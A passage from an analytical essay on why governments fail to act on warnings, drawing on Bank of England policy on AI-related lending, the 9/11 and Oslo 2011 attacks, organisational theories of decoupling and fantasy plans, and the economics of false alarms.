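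On the same day, the Bank announced a consultation on lowering the capital requirements of major British banks, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set the requirement as a percentage of a bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The committee had cut its benchmark from about 14% to about 13% in December 2025, and the consultation is meant to bring requirements into line. A bank with £100 billion of assets, weighted for risk, would need about £13 billion of capital under the new benchmark, down from about £14 billion.

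The two announcements may be consistent. The lower requirements concern lending inside Britain, and large technology companies borrow mostly from investors around the world. British banks also passed a severe stress test in 2025. The committee warned that cutting requirements "much further would risk financial instability".

Still, capital protects a bank against all kinds of losses, including those from dangers the committee has just described as growing. Banks had been asking for relief. City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* reports that their trade body, UK Finance, claimed the rules had led them to build up as much as £54 billion of extra capital. There is no public evidence that this claim was decisive. The Bank cited the strength of the banks and the needs of the economy, which are also reasons one would expect it to give in good times.

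No measure aimed specifically at AI borrowing appears to have followed by 5 December 2026. Nine days is too short a time to judge, but in December 2025 the Bank had already warned of a possible "sharp correction" in technology shares, in the same report that announced the first cut in bank capital since 2008, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. It also noted then that AI companies' debts were growing quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) told investors and lenders to allow for sudden market-wide sales in their own risk management, which relied on firms to act for themselves.

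The committee can also change the countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital that regulators can raise when risks build up and release in a downturn. It left the buffer at 2% in autumn 2026 while warning about the risks from AI, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). A higher buffer would have made British banks safer but done little to slow borrowing by American companies.

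American regulators have more influence over the banks closest to that borrowing. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve found that the largest American banking groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

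## How general warnings of terrorism fail to change security on the ground

Officials who wanted to prevent terrorism had fewer opponents than bank regulators in 2004, who would have had to restrain profitable firms to make banks safer. In both the United States and Norway, the officials' concerns reached the head of government. But most of the warnings were strategic, with no date or named attackers, and somebody still had to turn them into an order to search passengers differently or block a particular street. Nobody in the United States did so in time. The Norwegian government ordered a street closed, but it was still open almost seven years later.

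### American warnings before September 2001

Two agencies could have made the attacks of September 11, 2001 harder to carry out. The FBI investigated terrorism in the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was legally responsible for regulating civil aviation security, as the bipartisan 9/11 Commission (2004) noted.

In December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, wrote in a memo, "We are at war." He wanted no people or resources spared at the CIA or the other intelligence agencies. Only a few senior people received the memo. The head of the National Security Agency thought it was meant for the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, and it had little effect on either group. Tenet did not command the FBI or the FAA, so the memo did not oblige them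 to do anything.

Official commissions also warned of attacks at home. In 1997 a White House commission on aviation security, led by Vice-President Al Gore, told President Clinton that terrorists now had targets inside the United States. It asked for a computer system to pick out passengers for closer checks, and airlines introduced one. In 1999 the Hart-Rudman commission on national security predicted that Americans would die on American soil, possibly in large numbers. Early in 2001 it asked the new president and Congress to create a homeland security agency. In May President Bush asked his vice-president to review domestic preparedness, but there was still no new agency by September. Even if Congress had agreed at once, merging several departments would hardly have changed airport security that summer.

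Intelligence reports about al-Qaeda increased in the spring of 2001 and peaked in June and July, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report. Between 20 January and 10 September, the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles from the CIA, included more than 40 items related to Osama bin Laden. Most of the reports concerned threats overseas, and the US government responded there by closing its embassy in Yemen, moving warships out of port in Bahrain and working with some 20 countries to break up suspected cells.

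Bush asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts answered on 6 August with an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the country. The analysts did not recommend anything. Most of the article was history, but it also mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks" and about 70 FBI investigations under way. Bush later told the Commission that he had found the article historical and the number of investigations heartening.

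Only a few top officials received the brief. The next day the CIA sent a wider group an article with the same title, but without the reference to hijackings or the number of investigations. The attorney general, who oversaw the FBI, was in the wider group. The Commission found that nobody called a meeting of the National Security Council or its counterterrorism group about the article. It also found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed a possible attack inside the country again before September 11.

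### What the FBI and the aviation regulator did

In April the FBI asked its field offices for information about Sunni extremists, but did not mention a threat inside the United States. On 2 July it told police forces and federal agencies to "exercise extreme vigilance" without suggesting specific measures. On 19 July its acting director, Thomas Pickard, told the heads of the field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to find out whether anyone was planning one.

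Senior officials thought the FBI was doing more than it was. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, understood that the FBI had told all 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspects, but the FBI could find no record of such an order. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, assumed the FBI was doing what it needed to do, an assumption he later called dangerous.

The FAA could order airlines to adopt new security procedures. It issued a few such orders in the summer of 2001, but none tightened security at airport checkpoints or on board. Otherwise it mostly sent circulars urging airlines to "exercise prudence", which left each airline to decide whether to spend any money on more security. Between 1 May and 11 September the FAA also gave airlines 27 special security briefings, of which two covered hijackings overseas and none covered suicide hijackings.

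On the morning of September 11, 2001, the computerized passenger-screening system selected Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission reports that, under the rules of the time, the only consequence was that staff kept his checked bags off the plane until he had boarded. This was a sensible precaution against a bomber who checks a suitcase and doesn't board, but it was useless against a hijacker. The government had acted on the 1997 warning, but with a measure suited to an older kind of attack.

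Four days after the September 11 attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote to Condoleezza Rice that the FAA and other agencies had known a major attack was coming and that it could be in the United States. He had met with several of the agencies on 5 July. But people at that meeting recalled being told not to pass the information on, and an immigration official who asked for a summary to share with field offices never received one. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the domestic agencies had no plan for such a threat and that nobody had told them to make one.

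The agencies had some excuse, because the reports contained few details and the Commission could not say whether they referred to the September plot. Stricter checkpoints did not require knowing which flights were in danger, but they would have delayed passengers across the country for an unknown length of time. A senior official would have had to decide that the delays were worthwhile, and the officials who had seen the most alarming intelligence were not in charge of airports.

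### A recommended closure in Oslo

On 22 July 2011 a right-wing extremist parked a van containing a bomb of about 950 kg outside the Oslo tower that housed the prime minister's office and the justice ministry. The explosion killed eight people. He then attacked a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya, where 69 more people died, nearly all from gunshot wounds.

A bomb at the government quarter was a familiar scenario to the police. The official 22 July Commission (22. juli-kommisjonen, 2012) reports that for five years the police emergency response unit had treated explosive attacks on the government quarter and on parliament as its two most relevant exercise scenarios. The national police directorate was planning a large exercise on a bombing of the quarter for autumn 2011.

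The work on closing the street began after the attacks on the United States. The most senior civil servant in the prime minister's office took up her post two months later and found the government's security plans out of date. Her office asked police and defence experts to study the quarter, and they reported in June 2004. In one of their simulations, a 2,000 kg bomb exploded three metres from the tower's entrance, almost exactly where the van later stood. They found that people on the lowest floors would have little chance of surviving.

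A working group wanted to close Grubbegata, which ran past the entrance, and nearby Akersgata to vehicles. The project's leaders expected political resistance, so they proposed permanently closing only Grubbegata and installing barriers in Akersgata that guards could raise if the threat increased. The report recommended 179 measures in all. The cabinet's security committee approved it on 12 August 2004 and asked for "high priority" but set no deadline.

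The government had therefore named the risk, chosen the remedy and assigned a ministry to carry it out. The table shows what took up the time after that. Its dates come from the 22 July Commission and from Stortinget's *Åpen høring i kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen* (2012), the record of a parliamentary hearing.

| Period | What happened to the closure | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 to September 2005 | The state prepared its first proposal to the city | 13 |
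| September 2005 to February 2008 | The city considered the proposal, nearly rejected it and then approved it | 30 |
| February 2008 to January 2009 | The state prepared a further plan that the city required | 11 |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | The state revised that plan and the city approved it | 16 |
| June to October 2010 | The state applied for a building permit and the city granted it | 5 |
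| October 2010 to July 2011 | Work on the barriers began, with the southern end of the street still open | 9 |

The city was slow and for a time opposed the closure, but for about half of the 83 months the next step was up to the state, which was drafting, correcting or building. The state's January 2009 plan and first permit application were both incomplete. The barriers were due to be ready in September or October 2011.

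### Why the city hesitated

Closing a street permanently required a change to the zoning plan, which was the city's responsibility. The city's planning officials supported the change, but in June 2007 the city government recommended rejecting it, arguing that the closure would leave the area deserted after office hours and inconvenience drivers. A local newspaper and an association of property owners had objected on similar grounds.

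The politicians had not seen the classified analysis. In October 2007 the national police director described the danger to members of the city's planning committee, but she could not tell them everything because the meeting was public. The committee voted against the closure in November. In January 2008 she met privately with the mayor, Fabian Stang, and the prime minister's office invited him in a few days later. Stang then spoke to other politicians, and the city council approved the closure on 27 February, just over a month after his first briefing.

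Stian Berger Røsland, who led the city government in 2012, told Stortinget that this raised the question of what would have happened if the state had shared its assessments earlier. Ola Elvestuen, who had led the planning committee and whose party voted against the plan, said at the same hearing that the dispute was largely about the design of the street. He added that the city could have allowed temporary barriers or retractable bollards without a new zoning plan. The police director had told the committee that retractable bollards would not be good enough in Grubbegata. They would still have been better than leaving the street open.

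To keep some control over the design, the council also required a detailed development plan, which meant another public consultation and another political vote. Stang said he had not realised how much this would delay the work. The state took months to notice the new requirement.

### Many responsible bodies and little pressure

The ministry of government administration was in charge of the project. Its property agency, Statsbygg, had to carry out the building work, and another agency supplied the guards. The prime minister's office had started the project and followed it for the first few years. The justice ministry oversaw the police and coordinated civil security, and the National Security Authority was supposed to inspect sensitive buildings.

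The administration ministry planned a steering group but never set one up. Two officials ran the project, and their leader told the 22 July Commission that nobody had pressured him. The director of Statsbygg said nobody had told him speed mattered, and that he would otherwise have run tasks in parallel. Neither of the two ministers who led the administration ministry from October 2005 had read the 2004 report, although one pressed for the closure in 2007 when the city turned against it.

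The prime minister's office believed it had handed the follow-up to the justice ministry at a meeting in April 2008. The justice officials who attended did not remember the meeting. In a review sent to the justice ministry in May 2010, the police director called it worrying that important measures were still missing. A senior official at the ministry wrote on the review that staff should meet the administration ministry in August to go through the measures. The note went straight to the archive by mistake, and the administration ministry's leaders first heard of the police director's concern from the Commission.

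An inspection might have revealed the problem, but the National Security Authority had never inspected the physical security of the quarter. It was waiting for detailed rules under a 1998 security law, and the rules took effect only in January 2011. To protect the quarter sooner, the state could have adopted a zoning plan itself, and the project team could have put up temporary barriers while the permanent ones were under construction, but the Commission found no sign that anyone had considered either.

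So little changed at the entrance that illegally parked vehicles were an everyday sight. A guard in the control room noticed the van on a camera two or three minutes after it arrived. The guards assumed it was another delivery vehicle in the wrong place, and it exploded a few minutes later.

The 2004 report did lead to other improvements. By the end of 2006 the ministry had installed more cameras and alarms and stopped the public from walking through the tower's lobby. Workers finished covering the windows with protective film in February 2011, and the justice ministry later said that the film had probably saved many lives. Most of these measures concerned the state's own buildings, so the ministry could carry them out without the city's agreement.

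### Leadership and culture or money and law

The 22 July Commission concluded in its *Preliminary English Version of Selected Chapters* (2012) that the government could have prevented the bombing of the government quarter by carrying out measures it had already adopted. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg accepted that closing the street had taken too long (Office of the Prime Minister, *Stoltenberg*). A closed street would have kept the van away from the entrance, but it would not necessarily have stopped the bomber, who could have chosen another target or parked in Akersgata.

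The Commission decided that the main lessons were about leadership, cooperation, culture and attitudes, more than about resources, legislation or formal organisation, although it had expected to spend much of its time on the balance between openness and security. It says that budgets never limited the work on the government quarter. In the British inquiry into Covid-19, by contrast, witnesses named a shortage of resources more often than any other cause of inaction.

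Part of the difference comes from the kind of work. Closing Grubbegata was one job with a modest cost, and a minister could probably have sped it up by asking about it every month. Preparing health and social care for a pandemic takes many people several years, so it suffers badly when managers move staff elsewhere.

The contrast is also less sharp than the two inquiries' conclusions suggest. The Norwegian Commission thought a team of two was too small, which is a shortage of staff even if there was enough money. Money was also a problem outside the 2004 plan. The administration ministry twice turned down requests for a new control room. The second proposal would have cost about 37 million kroner. In the existing room, two guards watched about 300 cameras on a wall of 16 screens and two monitors.

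Røsland emphasized the law more. He asked whether cities should decide on security measures for national institutions, and whether planning rules had become too complicated. The rules did cause delays, but the state could legally have bypassed the city and did not try. This supports the Commission's view that leadership was the greater problem.

Security culture is harder to check than a budget or a statute. When the 22 July Commission surveyed ministry employees, 34% said that their workplace culture promoted security to a large or very large degree. Of roughly 2,900 who answered another question, 828 said that they had voiced concern about security at the government quarter before the attack, but only 91 had raised it with a security officer. The survey took place after the bombing, so some may have remembered voicing more concern than they had. It still suggests that many employees saw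 the weakness but few reported it to anyone responsible for correcting it.

### Dahl's theory of warning and receptivity

Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, offers a general explanation in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). Many studies of surprise attacks examine only the failures, and find that analysts did not put the clues together or that leaders ignored them. Dahl also studied attacks that officials had prevented. He argues that strategic warnings are common before both failures and successes and seldom lead to action. Prevention usually requires precise, tactical intelligence and receptive leaders, who take the threat seriously and trust the people reporting it.

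Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway. American commanders knew in late 1941 that war with Japan was likely, but they had no precise warning of an attack on Hawaii. Six months later, codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and he believed them and set an ambush. In 1993 an informant inside a group planning to bomb New York landmarks told the FBI who was involved and what they intended. The bombing of the World Trade Center a few months earlier had made officials ready to listen, and they arrested the plotters. Before the embassy bombings of 1998, officials had mostly general warnings and did much less. He also collected foiled plots against American targets and found that informants, undercover officers and tips from the public had typically exposed them.

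This evidence has two problems. First, it is hard to tell how receptive leaders were except by whether they acted, and using that test makes the theory true by definition. Second, a collection of foiled plots will understate what governments achieve by acting on strategic warnings, because an attacker who gives up when a street has a barrier leaves none of the arrests and court records that a foiled plot does.

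The American case fits the theory fairly well, since the warnings of summer 2001 were urgent but vague. Officials did have some precise information. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect and later one of the hijackers, had an American visa, but he did not go on the watchlist until 24 August 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that four days later an FBI analyst asked the New York office to look for him and marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. Officials knew his name but not his plans, and those handling the request did not treat it as an emergency.

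Oslo is a harder test, because the Norwegians knew what to do and where. They lacked only a date and an attacker, but this mattered a great deal. Several people told the 22 July Commission that the police would have closed the street if the security service had called the threat acute. The project leader was convinced that Norwegian intelligence would discover any plot in time. The law probably also discouraged an early closure, because the police could close a street temporarily only in response to a concrete threat. Dahl's theory explains this lack of urgency well.

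The theory explains the 2004 decision less well. Ministers approved 179 measures without any sign of a particular plot, and officials carried out many of them. The theory needs a further distinction between agreeing to a measure and completing it. A strategic warning was enough to get the measures approved and some of the simpler work done, but not to keep officials going through five years of planning applications.

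The city's change of mind in 2008 supports what Dahl says about receptivity, with one difference. Stang acted on a strategic warning without new intelligence about terrorists, because he learned how vulnerable the government's buildings were. But neither he nor the prime minister's office stayed interested after the vote. Leaders who receive a tactical warning need to stay interested for a few days or weeks, whereas closing Grubbegata required several leaders in different offices to stay interested for years. The bombing itself had a more lasting effect. In the debate about rebuilding the quarter, the security argument "trumped all forms of criticism", according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *After The bomb*.

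Waiting for a tactical warning would probably not have worked in Norway. The 22 July Commission thinks the security service could have become aware of the bomber before the attacks if the service had worked better, partly because customs had passed on a tip about his purchases. But the commission found no grounds for saying the service could and should have averted the attacks. A barrier across Grubbegata would have stopped his van there even if the service had known nothing about him.

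## Whether acknowledgement takes the place of action

After Norwegian ministers approved the security plan for the government quarter in 2004, each office involved could assume that another was carrying it out. Some sociologists and political scientists think acknowledging a danger often has this effect. A government that names a risk or adopts a plan satisfies people who would otherwise have kept pressing it to act, so it may become less likely to deal with the danger.

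If acknowledgement takes the place of action, a government would have done more about a risk if it had said less about it. This is a stronger claim than decoupling, which means only that an organisation's words and deeds differ.

### Structures kept for appearance

The theory of decoupling comes largely from two American sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they asked why organisations have so many departments, programmes and written procedures that bear little relation to their daily work. The usual explanation, that these structures coordinate the work, could not be complete, because earlier researchers had found that staff often broke the rules and that many decisions had no effect.

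Meyer and Rowan start instead from shared beliefs about what a properly run organisation looks like. People expect a large employer to have a safety department, so an employer without one looks negligent and may lose support or a court case. Employers therefore create safety departments whether or not these make anyone safer. The expected structures often get in the way of practical work or conflict with one another. Managers deal with this by letting staff work in their own way, on the shared assumption that everyone is doing their job. They avoid close inspections, which would expose how the work differs from the official structure.

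One of their examples is a No Smoking sign. A building owner needs one to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces it.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. It is harder to tell whether a school has educated its pupils than whether a car works. Preparedness for a rare disaster is harder still to judge, because a country may go decades without needing it. The theory fits the British pandemic programme quite well. The Cabinet Office's planning unit had no remit to inspect other departments' plans, and Hancock took comfort from a readiness board that had stopped meeting. It fits Exercise Cygnus less well, because the government tested its plans and recorded that they were not good enough.

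Meyer and Rowan's theory explains how a gap between words and deeds can last for years. It doesn't imply that the words make behavior worse, for example that a No Smoking sign makes people smoke more. Meyer and Rowan also take no position on whether the gap harms society.

### Talk that compensates for inaction

Nils Brunsson, who studied Swedish local governments, came closer to the stronger claim in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986). A company can often choose customers who want much the same thing, but a government needs support from groups with incompatible demands, such as lower taxes and better services. It can't satisfy them all through its actions, but it can act as one group wants, make a formal decision that pleases another and talk in a way that pleases a third.

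Brunsson calls this hypocrisy, although no individual has to be a hypocrite. Politicians may make a promise, a council may weaken it in a compromise, and a department with its own preferences may then do something else. He adds that talk in one direction can make it easier to act in the opposite direction. He suggests this may be why a liberal government carried out Sweden's most extensive nationalisation of industry in the late 1970s, after 44 years of socialist rule.

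In his main example, a city could afford only one large investment. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last and left it out of the budget. The only project the city carried out the following year was a new town hall.

The politicians evidently thought they could win support with a promise they might not keep. But the example does not show that the city would have built the school without the promise. Parents might have pressed harder, or given up on the school.

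Register entries and international declarations, including those from AI summits, are talk in Brunsson's sense. Brunsson also argues that organisations that want to act tend to consider only one or two options and dwell on the advantages. Careful comparison of many options brings out doubts and disagreements, which can weaken the will to act. If so, Hallett's proposal that officials study a wider range of scenarios could keep them discussing risks instead of deciding what to do. But concentrating on one scenario is also dangerous. British officials who did so with influenza prepared for the wrong disease.

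### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke applied similar ideas to disaster plans. He went to Alaska in July 1989, a few months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil firms, was responsible for the immediate response and had a 248-page plan. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke compared the plan's scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill with what happened.

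| | What the planners assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots and waves under 2 feet | Calm water at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers around the ship | In place within 5 hours | In place after at least 35 hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | No estimate of when they would arrive | 4,000 gallons available, nearly 500,000 needed |
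| Coordination | Flawless communication between agencies | Confusion over who would take important decisions |

The planners also expected to recover half the oil at sea. Clarke later wrote, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, that no response to an open-water spill had ever recovered even 20%.

Clarke calls such plans fantasy documents. Organisations write them when they have to appear able to control a danger that nobody knows how to control. Planners borrow from something they do understand. In Alaska, they took assumptions that might work for a small oil spill in sheltered water and applied them to a huge one. This turned an unknown into figures that regulators could approve. Clarke argues that these documents make danger seem normal, because organisations use them to claim that the problem is under control.

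Government agencies shared responsibility with the oil companies. When Alyeska objected to including a large spill in its plan, calling one "highly unlikely", state regulators insisted, but they then accepted two pages of detail that assumed good weather. Clarke therefore rejects greed as a sufficient explanation. Many of the people he interviewed described the organisations involved as complacent, and the Coast Guard had reduced its ability to monitor ships near the port.

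Clarke developed the argument in his book *Mission Improbable* (1999). One case is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace managers who died and what transport would be available. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) points out that Clarke wavers on whether fantasy documents have no effect or make matters worse. In parts of the book, Clarke describes organisations that write a plan and carry on as before. Towards the end of the book, he describes them as becoming less vigilant because they believe the plan will work. Guillén suspects that the plans do harm but wants better evidence.

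The Alaskan case suggests how the harm might come about. Clarke doubts that any amount of equipment could have contained a slick of that size, so a more honest plan would not have saved much of the coast once the ship had run aground. But if the regulators had admitted that nobody could recover the oil, they would have had a stronger reason to prevent a spill, for example by watching ships more closely. They might not have acted on it, since the Coast Guard may have cut its monitoring for reasons unrelated to Alyeska's plan.

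### Why an official may prefer a plan on file

Voters tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often have more to lose from blame than to gain from credit. Political scientists call the resulting behaviour blame avoidance, which includes keeping awkward subjects off the agenda and passing decisions to others. Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *The Blame Game* that institutions would work better if people understood this behaviour.

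Risk management can become a way to avoid blame. Hood and Rothstein warned in *Business Risk Management in Government* that officials could use the paper trail from a risk assessment as a "procedural defence" for doing nothing of substance, and that organisations might push responsibility onto whichever body was politically weakest. *The Risk Management of Everything* describes a wider trend in which governments, insurers and professions pay increasing attention to risks to themselves. A health ministry, for instance, risks a later inquiry finding that it had no pandemic plan. It can remove that risk by filing a plan, even one that would do little about a pandemic.

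The table shows the choice for an official who expects to stay in post for three years and is responsible for managing the risk of a disaster that has a 3% chance of happening each year. There is a 91% chance (0.97³) that the disaster will not happen in that time.

| Choice | If there is no disaster | If there is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Write nothing | No complaints | Blame for failing to foresee it |
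| File a plan | Some credit for diligence | A defence, unless somebody examines the plan |
| Pay for a costly measure | Complaints about the expense | Less harm, but perhaps little credit |

The plan is the safest choice for the official's career, which helps explain why governments produce so many plans and why the Covid-19 Inquiry found that processes had replaced solutions. But an official who could not file a plan would probably write nothing rather than choose the costly measure, because there is a 91% chance of no disaster. For such an official, the plan takes the place of action only if it also quietens someone who could have forced the official to act, such as a minister or a campaign group.

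### Acknowledgement as a source of pressure

The opposite view is that officials who put a danger on record make it harder to ignore, because the record can be used against them. Marcus and Nichols (1999) write in *On the Edge* that after industrial accidents, the victims' lawyers "invariably" find a warning that the company did not fully acknowledge. "Invariably" is probably too strong, because warnings are easier to recognise after an accident and lawyers have less reason to take cases where there was no warning. Still, a company or government that expects such a search has a motive to act on what it has written down.

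After the Exxon Valdez spill, critics used Alyeska's response plan against the company. The plan had satisfied regulators, but now anyone could compare its assumptions with what had happened. If the state had not insisted that the plan include a scenario for a large spill, critics would have had less to compare.

In their public inquiries, Hallett and the 22 July Commission could similarly compare what each government had done with what its own documents said. Without those documents, both governments could more easily have argued that nobody had foreseen the danger.

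A law that requires a risk assessment can also require the government to prepare, as the British and American laws do. The wording of such a duty limits its strength. The American law, for example, sets no deadline for the strategy.

Finally, an assessment helps people inside government who already want to act, and it can still be useful years after it seems to have stalled. The private briefings that persuaded Oslo's mayor to support closing Grubbegata came more than three years after the 2004 report. The street was still open when the bomb went off, but the report had also led to protective film on the windows, which probably saved many lives.

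The Norwegian report was secret, so it did not work through public pressure. The British report on Exercise Cygnus did become public, and the government eventually replaced the influenza strategy that the organisers had wanted reviewed. By then there had been a pandemic and a public inquiry, either of which might have led to a new strategy without the report.

Meyer and Rowan also argue that people who publicly commit themselves to an official structure often work behind the scenes to make it succeed, partly to avoid embarrassment. A civil servant whose name is on a pandemic plan may call hospitals to check that they can carry it out, even if no rule requires this.

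Accountability also gives writers a reason to make documents bland or keep them secret, especially documents likely to be used in court or at an inquiry. Marcus and Nichols note that before the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, an internal examination had found 50 defects and labelled them all "minor". Hood and Rothstein feared that governments trying to limit blame would publish less about their errors and so learn less from them. An outside body's assessment avoids part of this problem because its writers are not describing their own failures.

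### How to tell which effect is stronger

The cases from Sweden and Alaska cannot show whether acknowledgement takes the place of action, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the city without the promise or in the port without the plan. The best substitute would be to compare spending on risks after a government lists them with spending on similar risks that it did not list.

Suppose spending on a newly listed risk rises from £40 million to £50 million over five years. Judging whether the register helped requires a comparison with similar unlisted risks. If spending on those rose from £40 million to £60 million, that would suggest that listing the risk had reduced the pressure to act on it. If spending on them stayed at £40 million, listing the risk would seem to have increased spending on it.

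Testing whether acknowledgement takes the place of action would be hard, because governments tend to list dangers that already worry ministers, and budgets for those dangers might have grown anyway. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing risks that only just qualified for a government's risk register with risks that only just missed it. They would also have to count trained staff, stocks and completed building work rather than just spending, since a department can spend its money on more documents. They would have to allow enough time for projects to finish, since a study in 2010 would still have counted the protective film in Oslo as unfinished.

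An experiment could test the effect on public opinion more directly. Researchers could tell one group of voters that the government considers a pandemic a serious risk, tell a second group the same thing and add that the government has a plan, and tell a third group nothing. If acknowledging the risk relieves pressure on the government, the first group should want less spending on pandemic preparedness than the third. If only the plan relieves pressure, the second group should want less than the first.

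The British record gives some reason to think that assuring people a risk is being handled does more harm than acknowledging the risk. Preparation roughly followed the ranking of risks, since officials did more for influenza than for other new diseases. The two risks were too different for a fair comparison, but there is no sign that a high ranking reduced preparation. However, readers who believed officials' assurances that a national plan for SARS existed had no reason to ask for one.

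Governments can also fail to act when they acknowledge a risk without offering reassurance. Northern Ireland's health department was open about its inadequate planning but still did too little before Covid-19 arrived.

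## When not acting on a warning is reasonable

The failures described so far became known because disasters followed. Governments also receive many warnings of disasters that never happen, and no country could afford to act on all of them. Some officials who did not act on a warning may have made a sensible choice that turned out badly.

### Ambiguous evidence and constant alert

The best-known defence of such officials comes from the study of surprise attacks. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence of an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, analysts hesitate between readings of it, and reforms made after one failure tend to weaken before the next. Betts found each of the usual remedies either impractical or likely to create new problems.

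One remedy is to plan for the worst case, as British officials do when they compile their risk register. A government that treated every suspicious troop movement as the start of a war would rarely be caught unprepared, but it would pay for repeated mobilisations, its staff would stop taking alerts seriously, and it might frighten its enemy into striking first.

Something like this happened in Israel in 1973. In the spring the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for an Egyptian attack that the head of military intelligence did not expect. No attack came. According to Betts, Elazar lost credibility and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. He still did what he could on his own authority. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how he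 put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false, because an attacker who sees the other side mobilise may call off the attack. A record of accurate forecasts can also mislead. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and reputedly said he had been wrong only twice. He would have been right in about 96% of those years but would have failed to predict either world war.

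Betts still attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, cites research on three cases in which American intelligence did give unambiguous warning: the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise the warnings because they conflicted with the policies those leaders were pursuing.

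### How often an alarm is right

Even a good warning system can give mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a threat is real in 1% of years, and a warning system catches 90% of real threats but also sounds in 10% of years without one. The table shows what to expect over 1,000 years.

| | Threat is real | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
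| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct, so a minister who ignored all of them would be right 11 times out of 12.

Responding to every alarm can still be worthwhile, even when most are false. If the government responds to all 108 alarms, it pays for 108 responses and averts nine losses, so responding saves money when the loss averted is more than twelve times the cost of a response. A £100 million response would be worthwhile if it prevented £2 billion of damage in a real emergency, but not if it prevented £1 billion. This comparison should include only the damage the response would prevent, which may be much less than the total damage.

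People who issue warnings can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real threats. American tornado forecasters made this trade-off in the 2010s. One told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that their skill had not changed but that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning".

Suppose a stricter version of the system catches 70% of real threats and sounds in 2% of quiet years. Over 1,000 years it gives about 27 alarms, of which 7 are right. A minister would find it far more credible, since about one alarm in four is right, but it misses three real threats instead of one. The more sensitive system averts two more losses but requires about 81 more responses, so it is better only if averting one loss justifies more than about 41 responses. A sensitive alarm therefore suits a minor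 response, such as checking a list of suspects, while a disruptive response, such as closing an airport, calls for a stricter one.

Officials' judgements probably contain too many false alarms. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 estimates by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, meaning they believed things that turned out to be untrue. A minister therefore has some reason to discount such officials' predictions.

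### The influenza campaigns of 1976 and 2009

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested it had infected up to 230 others at the base. In March President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began in October, and in ten weeks about 45 million people received the vaccine.

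The pandemic never came, and the virus apparently did not spread beyond Fort Dix. The vaccine, however, seems to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases in total. The government stopped the programme in December, and the next administration removed the head of the Center for Disease Control, who had recommended it. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* describes the same imbalance in intelligence work, where a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning faces a "visible, attributable price".

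Making the vaccine was easier to defend than giving it to everyone immediately. Suppose officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 1%, expected one to kill 500,000 Americans and thought vaccination would save a fifth of them. The programme would have saved 1,000 lives on average, which could justify considerable expense and some risk. But the government could also have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak. If the virus had then spread fast, some people would have died because of the delay, since vaccinating a country takes months. By the autumn, though, no other outbreak had appeared, and the case for starting vaccination was weaker than in March.

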